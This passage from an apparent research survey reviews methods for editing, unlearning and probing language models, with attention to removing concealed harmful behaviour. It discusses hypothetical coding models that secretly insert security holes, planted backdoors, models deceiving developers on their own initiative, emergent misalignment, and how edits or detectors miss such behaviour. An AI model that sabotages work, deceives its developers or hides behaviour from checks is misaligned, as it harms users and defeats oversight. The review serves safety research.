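The edit worked, and the researchers could say in advance what it would do and why. They compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. They trained this addition on the same matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing other predictions as little as possible. With only 10 training examples, LoRA changed predictions on nearby text less than the hand edit did, but changed predictions on general text more. With 947 examples, it changed both less than the hand edit did.

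The researchers used the decomposition to pick LoRA's training examples, choosing passages where their chosen subcomponent mattered. So VPD was useful for locating the behaviour, but ordinary training was better at changing it. A detection-only plan could likewise use interpretability to find the examples and retraining to make the change.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that "the example is cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them. The task was also easier than removing a behaviour. A strong enough write direction can override the other five emoticon subcomponents, but stopping the model from recognising emoticons would probably require changing all six. The result is also visible in the output, unlike a tendency that the model conceals.

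### Grounding the parts in activations

VPD evaluates its parts largely by their effect on the model's final output, which is a weak guide when many layers separate a part from that output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposed ASPD, a method that works on one weight matrix at a time. It learns features of the activations and components of the weights together, with one component for each feature. A component switches on only when its feature is active, and the active components together must reproduce the matrix's own output.

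Cao and colleagues tested this on a single matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion weights. To check whether the components were meaningful, they gave another language model four examples on which a component was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On Qwen-3-8B, the model succeeded 57% of the time with ASPD components and 22% with VPD components.

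They also removed components from the weights to suppress a chosen feature, then divided the change in that feature by the change in all the others. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's ratio was 6.7 times the ratio from removing the same number of components at random. VPD's was 0.9 times, no better than random removal.

ASPD's absolute ratio is less encouraging. It was 0.053, so the target changed only about a twentieth as much as everything else did. This may be largely because there are far more other features than targets, but the edit was still far from affecting only the target. The comparison may also be unfair to VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to work on a whole model at once, but here the developers of a competing method ran it on single matrices.

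The two methods define a separable part differently. VPD requires that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left this requirement out of ASPD because including it gave mixed or worse results. ASPD's components are therefore easier to interpret and edit in larger models, but nothing in their training ensures that they are independent of each other. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices they targeted in GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model. Removing one pair of components suppressed a known attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating a name. Nobody has yet shown that either method can isolate something like a tendency to deceive.

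### Training a network to come apart

If trained networks don't separate cleanly, developers could train them differently. Filan and colleagues found that a penalty during training made very small networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, though the clusters don't necessarily correspond to distinct functions. More recent methods try to separate networks by function, but they have larger drawbacks.

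In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

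The researchers trained these sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and connections, or circuit, that could still do it with every other neuron frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. When the researchers removed a circuit and left everything else, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary.

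One circuit for closing strings needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong bracket, and it did. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may use a similar method.

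*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually. This was not true of the ordinary models in the comparison, which included the 70-million-weight Pythia-70m. But a weight with a clear role on one kind of text can be part of other circuits on other text, so explaining what it does doesn't guarantee that removing it is safe.

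Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable is also an unsolved problem. For more complicated tasks, the sparse models still spread concepts across several neurons that also served other functions, although less than ordinary models do.

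A less demanding option is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. The researchers changed one quotation-mark feature in a small sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. Changing a different feature had a weaker effect. They suggest training a sparse model this way for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. This could also help a detection-only plan, because the sparse model could be used to understand the ordinary one without editing it.

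Gradient routing takes another approach. The developer decides in advance where the network should store something, so that it is easy to remove later. Ordinary training computes a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would reduce the error on the current example. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies this by a mask that depends on the example:

change to a weight = −(learning rate) × (mask for this example and weight) × (gradient)

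The mask is usually 1 or 0. If a developer wants to confine knowledge of dangerous biology to one region of the network, they set the mask to 0 everywhere else for texts on that subject, so only that region learns from them. The developer can delete the region after training.

This made training less efficient. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares several versions of the method. The model trained with the original version finished with about the same error that a comparison model, trained on partly filtered data, had reached 20% of the way through its training. The original version blocks part of the error signal as it travels back through the network, which disrupts learning elsewhere. A newer version, SGTM, lets the signal pass and masks the updates to the protected weights. It gave a better trade-off between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest.

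Both methods require the developer to know before training what might need removing, and neither helps with a model that already exists. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) relaxes this somewhat by applying routing to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The developer attaches two adapters (small sets of extra weights) to an existing model, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags an example of unintended behaviour, the method blocks the update to the first adapter and doubles the update to the second, so the overall pressure to learn stays about the same. After training, the developer runs the model without the second adapter.

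With this kind of surgery, nobody has to find the mechanism afterwards, but the detector has to recognise the behaviour while the model is learning it. If the detector misses an example, that example also updates the adapter the developer keeps, and may leave the behaviour there.

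## Testing whether an edit removes a behaviour

Developers can also edit a model without first showing that its parts are separable, and judge the edit by its results. If a company edited its coding model to stop it from inserting security holes, it would want the edit to pass four tests:

1. The edit changes the target behaviour.
2. The change holds when users word their requests differently.
3. The rest of the model's behaviour stays the same.
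4. The change survives further training.

Researchers who edit facts usually measure the first three. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score each of them from 0 to 1. Suppose someone edits a model so that it completes "Paris is located in" with "Italy". If p is the probability of "Italy" before the edit and p′ is the probability afterwards, then

rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

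The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts, such as "Paris is situated in". The neighbourhood score uses a similar subject, such as Marseille, for which the answer shouldn't change:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

In an invented example, an edit raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.02 to 0.98 for Paris, so the rewrite score is 0.98. If the edit also raises it from 0.01 to 0.21 for Marseille, the neighbourhood score is only about 0.80.

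Nobody can check everything a model does, so a pass on the third test is always provisional. The fourth test comes mostly from research on unlearning, and papers on other kinds of edit often leave it out. This omission is serious for a company that keeps training its model after editing it.

### Single facts

ROME, the method for changing a stored fact, dates from 2022. Its inventors, Kevin Meng and colleagues, decided where to edit by using causal tracing, which tries to find where a model stores a fact. It has three steps:

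1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those activations contain.

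On average, the effect was largest in fairly early MLP layers, so ROME edits one of those. It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value. To replace that value with a new one, v, it adds a rank-one matrix:

W(new) = W + (v − Wk)rᵀ, where r = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Since rᵀk = 1, the new matrix maps k to exactly v. C summarises the keys the layer usually receives, and including it limits the edit's effect on other subjects.

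Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at its usual layer and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But for many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. At ROME's usual layer, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

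The last figure arises partly because nearly every edit worked, which left little variation to explain. Still, edits often worked where tracing had found little sign of the fact. The result also held for other editing methods, models and datasets. Hase and colleagues then tried several variants of the task, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most informative in a variant they designed to resemble it, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

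This is probably because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so edits at many different layers can make a new answer outweigh the old one. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the developer has found the original mechanism, let alone removed it. That may not matter when the edit corrects a wrong fact, but it matters more for sabotage, because the old mechanism might still act whenever the new one doesn't.

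ROME can also fail the third test in ways that standard benchmarks miss. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. They gave the original and edited models the same prompts and had another language model propose differences between the answers. They kept a difference only if it helped a further model match answers to the version that wrote them, on prompts that hadn't been used to propose it.

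A conventional test, which measures how likely the model is to say "yes" or "no" to statements about its personality and values, showed almost no change. But the free-form answers differed in many ways. The edited model often drifted towards Belarus, Albania and the USSR (one of the ten edits involved Tirana, Albania's capital), and described entertainers as political figures. More worryingly, the edited model also endorsed dominance more often and was more willing to justify harm or deception. These differences were fairly subtle, with average AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.71 depending on the set of prompts. Still, it is surprising that ten edits to facts affected the model's apparent ethics at all.

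### Memorised passages

Suppressing text is a different problem from changing a fact, because the developer has no particular replacement in mind. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tried to stop models from reproducing 20-token passages of text. An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

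The activation a depends on the input, while the vector v is part of the weights. Setting a to zero would remove everything the neuron contributes, including to unrelated features. Hakimi and colleagues therefore changed v instead, so that the neuron made a chosen word of the passage less likely.

They tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, could reproduce. After up to five of these changes per passage, they could still recover 24.45% of the passages in at least one of 21 attempts. If they had checked only the model's single most likely continuation, they would have recovered only 14.51%. With up to 20 changes per passage, the recovery rate fell to 2.05%. An earlier method left 32.02% recoverable on this model, but did better than the new one on the other three models they tested.

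The five-change edits disrupted 19.31% of the model's correct predictions of the suppressed words in other contexts, and the 20-change edits disrupted 53.34%. However, the five-change edits moved scores on general benchmarks by less than 0.4 percentage points.

Damage also built up when the researchers kept each edit and added more. They measured it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The original model's perplexity was 16.59. With the five-change version, perplexity rose by 1.30 after edits for 50 passages and by an average of 52.88 after edits for 100. The increase at 100 ranged from 1.51 to 107.65 depending on the order of the edits, so a developer couldn't easily predict when the model would break down.

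Hakimi and colleagues don't claim to have removed the information. Their recovery tests always started from the original prompt and involved no further training, so the results show suppression under those conditions but don't resolve the second and fourth tests.

### Faults and simple tasks

In November 2026, several groups studied weight-space programming, in which a language model inspects another network's weights and writes code to change them without gradient descent. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that started this work. GPT-6 Astra edited about 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model had been getting stuck in loops while reasoning. The edit mostly fixed that, and probably didn't teach the model much maths.

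Hu and colleagues repeated the search three times on the same model. One edit changed only 1,023 values and raised accuracy by 29.45 percentage points. Another changed over a million values and raised it by 5 points, and the third changed nearly two million and raised it by 27.3. The first edit also improved the model's scores on following instructions and on science problems, as one would expect from fixing a general fault. But on a 9-billion-weight model that already solved 97.7% of the maths problems, the best candidate edit raised accuracy by nearly 30 points on the development problems and lowered it by 0.35 points on new ones. Across their experiments, the agent gave up and kept the original weights in six of 16 searches.

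An edit can also improve a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to edit a 1.5-billion-weight maths model so that its solutions to differential equations matched reference answers more closely. The match improved by 24–32% on one type of equation, while random edits of the same size had almost no effect. But the agent's edits had only brought the model's notation closer to that of the reference answers, and the share of correct solutions didn't increase. The edits did make the model better at a second task, classifying the emotion in short comments. Its score on new examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45. A standard statistical method did about as well once the researchers specified which weights to change.

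The second test, rewording the prompt, shows whether an edit depends on the prompt's format. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave frontier models 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding a word's opposite, and asked them to edit the weights of a half-billion-weight model so that it performed the task. The frontier models often added a few units that detected the prompt's format and pushed the residual stream towards the task. Claude Fable 5.1's edits raised average accuracy from almost zero to 88.5%, about the same as putting the examples in the prompt. When the researchers rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13% with the edits but stayed at 89% with the examples in the prompt.

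Much of this brittleness came from how the researchers had set the task. When they showed the editor four wordings and told it that all four would count, average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%. However, accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit grew to about 8.7 million weights. A developer can therefore make an edit cover the wordings they think of, but the edit becomes less precise. This helps less with a concealed behaviour, because the developer may not know which wordings matter.

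In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that agents largely failed to patch language models without damaging other abilities when they had few chances to run the model. The Claude models did no better than chance at recognising when an edit was impossible because the model had never learned the necessary knowledge. Simpler methods may be enough for some faults. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) reports that fixed editing procedures can remove planted backdoors, which are behaviours tied to a specific trigger, without an agent. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) stops a small model's reasoning loops with tiny edits found by gradient descent.

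### Bodies of knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. It usually relies on further training rather than a targeted weight edit, so its failures don't necessarily apply to edits. But research on unlearning provides the best evidence on the fourth test.

That evidence needs some care, because training a model on the material a developer deleted will bring the knowledge back whether or not the deletion worked. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in 2024. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), they trained models on some of the forgotten facts and found that others, which weren't in the training data, came back too. In 2025, Łucki and colleagues, among others, restored forgotten answers with data that contained none of them. The simplest explanation is that the knowledge was still in the weights.

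Even this kind of test needs a comparison model retrained from scratch without the knowledge. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, which studies small networks that store facts as links between entities, the retrained model also recovered the missing facts after an update. In language models, the comparison has so far looked worse for unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning data tends to bring back the deleted content in an unlearned model, and attributes this to similar sentence structure in the fine-tuning data and the deleted text.

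Newer methods resist relearning better but don't fully prevent it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested Llama 2 on questions about invented authors. With several common methods, the knowledge returned rapidly during fine-tuning. The paper's new method slowed its return but fell short of retraining without the data. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored much better than most rivals on a model with 3 billion weights, but a single pass of fine-tuning on the deleted material still harmed its results.

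*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge. Most unlearning methods mainly change activations along the few directions in which they vary most, and fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. Targeting directions with less variation substantially reduced how much hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge came back. The theory in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also suggests that unlearning can make a model less likely to express knowledge while leaving the underlying structure in place. This theory applies only to knowledge gained through fine-tuning, whereas a model would probably have learned about weapons in its initial training.

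Unlearning does better on side effects. Pope and colleagues used their method on a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and found no differences on questions about personality and values, and only a mild loss of quality when the model completed sentences about people and other named things.

### Orders to lie

An edit can also change how a model responds to a certain kind of instruction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tried to stop models from lying when told to. They took 25 general-knowledge questions and gave each model two versions, one requesting a true answer and one a false answer. They then scored every weight in the attention and MLP layers:

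score = |weight| × (0.27 × activity when told to lie − 0.73 × activity when told to be truthful)

A weight's "activity" is the average size of the input it multiplies. A weight gets a positive score only if its activity is at least about 2.7 times as high under instructions to lie. The researchers then weakened, deleted or reversed the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix, choosing the strength of the edit separately for each model. In an 8-billion-weight model, that is hundreds of millions of weights, although many of them made little difference.

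The edit worked on all five models tested, which had about 3 to 8 billion weights. On one benchmark, it raised the share of honest answers the models gave when told to lie from 63.0% to 84.9% on average. The share was 77.4% with a system prompt telling the model to be honest and 78.7% with steering. The edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically significant on only three of the five models.

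The method also worked well when prompts were reworded. In a separate experiment on four models, the researchers built each edit from one prompt format and tested it on others. When the order to lie came in a single message, the edited models answered honestly 95.8% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the originals. In longer conversations, the edits made the Llama and Qwen models much more honest but made the Phi and Falcon models less honest.

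The main side effect was that compliance with legitimate requests for false statements fell by 8 to 29 percentage points on four models, mostly because the models corrected the facts instead. This might frustrate someone writing fiction, but many companies would accept it.

The edit made the model less likely to obey orders to lie, but it didn't affect lying when the model had an incentive to lie. This limitation matters more for safety, because a model that deceives its developers on its own initiative isn't obeying an order. An edit that the researchers built to stop Llama from following orders to be sexist also made it more honest, which suggests that both edits partly act on something general about following such orders. The researchers also assumed that nobody would modify the weights afterwards, so whether the effect survives further training is unknown.

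### Broad dispositions

The broadest target is a disposition that affects a model's behaviour across many subjects. One example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

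*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) investigated why the training has such a broad effect, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model process the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. Nadaf did this for code and three other subjects, and reduced the differences for each subject to a subspace of four directions in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. The model therefore seems to have had a shared representation of a reckless speaker before anyone trained it to behave badly.

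Nadaf then removed this persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model's activations produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any harmful training.

This looks like a success for surgery, but it depended on acting while the disposition was forming. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations of a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only about a third. Changing the weights was less effective still:

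- During training, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the gradient, so that the weights couldn't change along it. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% without this step.
- After training, Nadaf tried to isolate the general disposition from the model's ability to portray a bad character, then remove only the disposition. The ability suffered more than the disposition did.
- A second edit after training subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment.
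- A third edit removed the subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf measured the persona directions again in the edited model, about 97% of what they carried was still inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

Nadaf also tested the third edit by adding the persona directions back to the activations in increasing amounts. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. The test is demanding because an edit to the weights that write a signal can leave later layers' response to that signal unchanged. But the 97% figure shows that the model was also still producing the signal. A trigger prompt brought misaligned tendencies back in the edited model too, although Nadaf tried only one dose there.

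Nadaf's explanation is that the disposition shows up in one set of activation directions, while the weight changes that create it lie mostly elsewhere. The evidence for this is incomplete. All three edits after training used the same method to translate activation directions into weights, and that translation overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than chance would predict. Fine-tuning concentrated its changes in a different group of weight directions, which Nadaf never edited after training. Nadaf also judged the failed edits by the probabilities the model gave to prepared answers, without grading any answers the model wrote freely.

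These results come from one model and one method of fine-tuning. The successful intervention also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which was giving bad advice on a particular subject. Nadaf's measure of that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The drop isn't clear evidence of wider damage, because the lost behaviour was itself harmful and its measure overlaps with the one for misalignment. But it's unclear whether the intervention prevented misalignment specifically or stopped the model from representing bad characters at all, which might make it worse at writing fiction or anticipating an attacker.

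### Which targets resist editing

Edits work best when a developer can specify both the input and the desired change in the output, as with single facts, the notation of an answer, and the emoticon edit. Small edits can also fix faults that block an ability the model already has, such as reasoning loops. Obeying a recognisable kind of order is a broader behaviour. Editing can reduce it, but the model then handles legitimate requests noticeably worse.

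Bodies of knowledge and general dispositions are much harder to remove. The evidence is fairly strong for knowledge, because several groups have restored it after edits, using different methods and data. For dispositions, the evidence comes largely from Nadaf's single model, and a better choice of weights might change the result. The evidence for the successes is also weaker than the headline figures suggest, because the studies of memorised text and orders to lie don't report whether their edits survive further training.

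The company with the sabotaging coding model would need to know what causes the sabotage. If the model inserts security holes only in response to a fixed trigger, the problem resembles a planted backdoor, and an edit might remove it. If the sabotage comes from a general disposition, the same edit might suppress only the known cases. The company couldn't easily tell which had happened from the edited model's outputs, because the model could conceal any remaining sabotage.

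## Deciding whether a feature that resists editing can still be read

If a company fails to edit a feature out of its model, a detector for that feature may still work, depending on why the edit failed. The failure alone doesn't show that the feature is too entangled with others to be useful. The obvious explanation is that the feature overlaps with others, but overlap explains less than it seems to.

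### Two overlapping features

Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions, and it represents two features by the directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8, so they overlap heavily. If f₁ is active with strength a and f₂ with strength b, then

h = a f₁ + b f₂ = (a + 0.8b, 0.6b)

Reading h along f₁ itself gives a + 0.8b, which mixes the two features up. The probe w = (1, −4/3) does better:

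w·h = (a + 0.8b) − (4/3)(0.6b) = a

This probe reads f₁ exactly and is unaffected by f₂, because w is at right angles to f₂. But w has length 5/3, so random noise in the activations affects the reading 5/3 times as much as it would with a probe of length 1. This factor grows as the features get closer together, and would be about 7 if their dot product were 0.99.

Overlap seems to cause trouble when we edit. Deleting everything along f₁ leaves (0, 0.6b). That removes f₁, but it also shrinks f₂ from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), losing 64% of its squared length. Ablating the probe's direction w leaves f₂ unchanged but turns f₁ into (0.64, 0.48), which is 0.8 f₂. The probe would then read zero, while later layers would receive f₂ whenever they should have received f₁.

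The solution is to use both directions, reading with w and subtracting along f₁:

h(new) = h − (w·h) f₁ = b f₂

This removes f₁ and leaves f₂ alone, except that it writes some of the amplified noise back into the activations. So overlap alone doesn't make a feature uneditable. It is mainly a problem for developers who use the same direction to read and write a feature.

### What does make a feature hard to edit

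Real models probably have more features than dimensions. If we add a third feature, f₃ = (0, 1), to the example, no probe in two dimensions can read f₁ while ignoring both f₂ and f₃. When f₃ alone is active with strength 1, the probe w gives −4/3 instead of zero. A detector with a positive threshold correctly raises no alarm. But the edit subtracts −4/3 of f₁, which adds 4/3 of f₁ to an input that contained none. Even small reading errors that a threshold can hide are passed on to the rest of the model by an edit.

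The developer could fix this case by applying the edit only when the detector fires, but crowding also harms detection. If f₁ and f₃ are both active with strength 1, the reading is −1/3 and the detector misses f₁. How often this happens depends on how many features are active at once.

A model can also hold the same information in several layers, token positions or directions. A probe can read it from just one of these copies, but an edit has to change every copy the model uses. This redundancy helps a detection-only plan, since a developer who loses one copy may be able to read another.

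Editing also faces obstacles that don't affect a probe. A permanent edit has to alter the weights that produce f₁ or respond to it, and those weights may have other functions. They may also be hard to find, as in Nadaf's failed weight edits, where the weight changes behind a disposition lay mostly outside the directions in which it showed up. Even a clean removal can do harm if the model needs the feature for something legitimate, as a coding model needs to recognise insecure code.

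Finally, the model may not act on the feature at all, so an edit can remove the feature completely without changing the model's behaviour. This is the case that should worry someone who relies on detection.

### Deleting a property to see whether the model uses it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test for whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. It has four steps:

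1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Run the rest of the model on what remains and measure how much worse it performs.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a word-prediction model with about 110 million weights and 768-dimensional activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The unmodified model predicted about 94% of words correctly.

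| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

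Elazar and colleagues deleted six properties from BERT, one at a time, and found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much damage its removal caused. BERT clearly uses parts of speech. A probe can also read where phrases start and end, far better than the 59% that guessing would achieve, but deleting this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but this is less convincing because, in the control, deleting 738 random directions out of 768 was nearly as destructive.

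"Unused" may be too strong, because an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries, leaving a readable trace that nothing later depends on. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, deleting phrase-boundary information did lower its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

Barez and colleagues warn that the deletion can also leave some of the information behind or damage other concepts. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original removal method with two newer ones. With the original, random removals did more harm than targeted ones in two of three tests, which would suggest that the model wasn't using the property. This never happened with the newer methods. So some properties may look unused only because of how researchers removed them.

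### Why the best detector is rarely the best lever

The overlap example also explains why reading and steering work best with different directions. Suppose lies and honest statements differ only in f₁, while f₂ varies from text to text for unrelated reasons. The average activation over the lies minus the average over the honest statements then points along f₁. But the best linear detector points along w, because it has to cancel the variation in f₂. Steering with w would remove 0.8 units of f₂ for every unit of f₁ it added.

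Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder often puts weight on sources that carry no relevant signal, to cancel correlated noise. The standard remedy, due to Stefan Haufe and colleagues, is to multiply the decoder's weights by the data's covariance matrix. In the example, this recovers f₁ from w.

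Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart the two directions are in practice. They built a range of directions with the formula

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the property, Σ is the covariance within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a detector that cancels unrelated variation. As λ grows, w(λ) approaches the plain difference of averages. They tested truthfulness and sentiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, which have 8, 9 and 12 billion weights. To stop a direction from winning just by pushing harder, they compared steering effects at a fixed amount of disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text.

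The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of averages in all six combinations of model and property, and in 59 of 60 when the researchers also varied the layer. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of averages.

For sentiment, however, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of averages. A direction between the two steered better than either, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering. The finding is therefore only that the best detector isn't the best direction for steering, not that it can't steer at all.

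The researchers also moved directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred detectors kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, while the steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect. This is mildly encouraging for detection, but most pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' preset standards, and some of the steering loss may come from the maps.

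### Invented countries and code fences

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report the most striking gap between detection and control. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a chat model with 2 billion weights, about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000.

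The researchers then compared a direction that detects invented entities with one that makes the model refuse to answer. They built both from the model's output weights, for instance by contrasting words that open a cautious reply with words that open a confident one. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was only 0.12. The cosine between unrelated directions in this model is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so there was some alignment, although the two word lists shared a few words. A second detecting direction, computed from average activations, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Adding this second detecting direction to the activations made the model invent more answers.

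Output format behaved quite differently. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped it in code fences, the markers that tell a web page to display text as code. A single direction separated fenced from unfenced output, and adding that same direction to the activations removed the fences on every query.

Galeone and colleagues show that developers can't tell in advance whether a feature is steerable by computing the cosine between its detecting and steering directions. When they built a format detector from activations, it too was almost at right angles to the direction that controlled the format. The apparent match had come from using one vector for both detection and control. The two detectors of invented entities were also nearly at right angles to each other, with a cosine of 0.11, although both worked almost perfectly, so there is no single detecting direction to compare with the steering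 direction. Testing the steering direction as a detector was more informative. Its AUROC was about 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented entities.

Adding the detecting direction built from output weights reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%, so "failed control" is a little too strong. Rotating the direction 15° towards the refusal direction before adding it raised refusals from 40% to 73% on obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% on subtler ones, with one false alarm among 55 real questions. But on those questions, the researchers compared the rotated direction only with no intervention. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction did about as well, so the rotation may not be what helped.

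### A truth probe that the model does use

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-weight model, to give deceptive answers about whether factual statements were true. The probe could tell true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers broke the activations down into 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and ranked them by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the feature.

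The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Ablating these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's score more than the shared ones did, so much of what the probe weighted most heavily had little effect on the model's answers.

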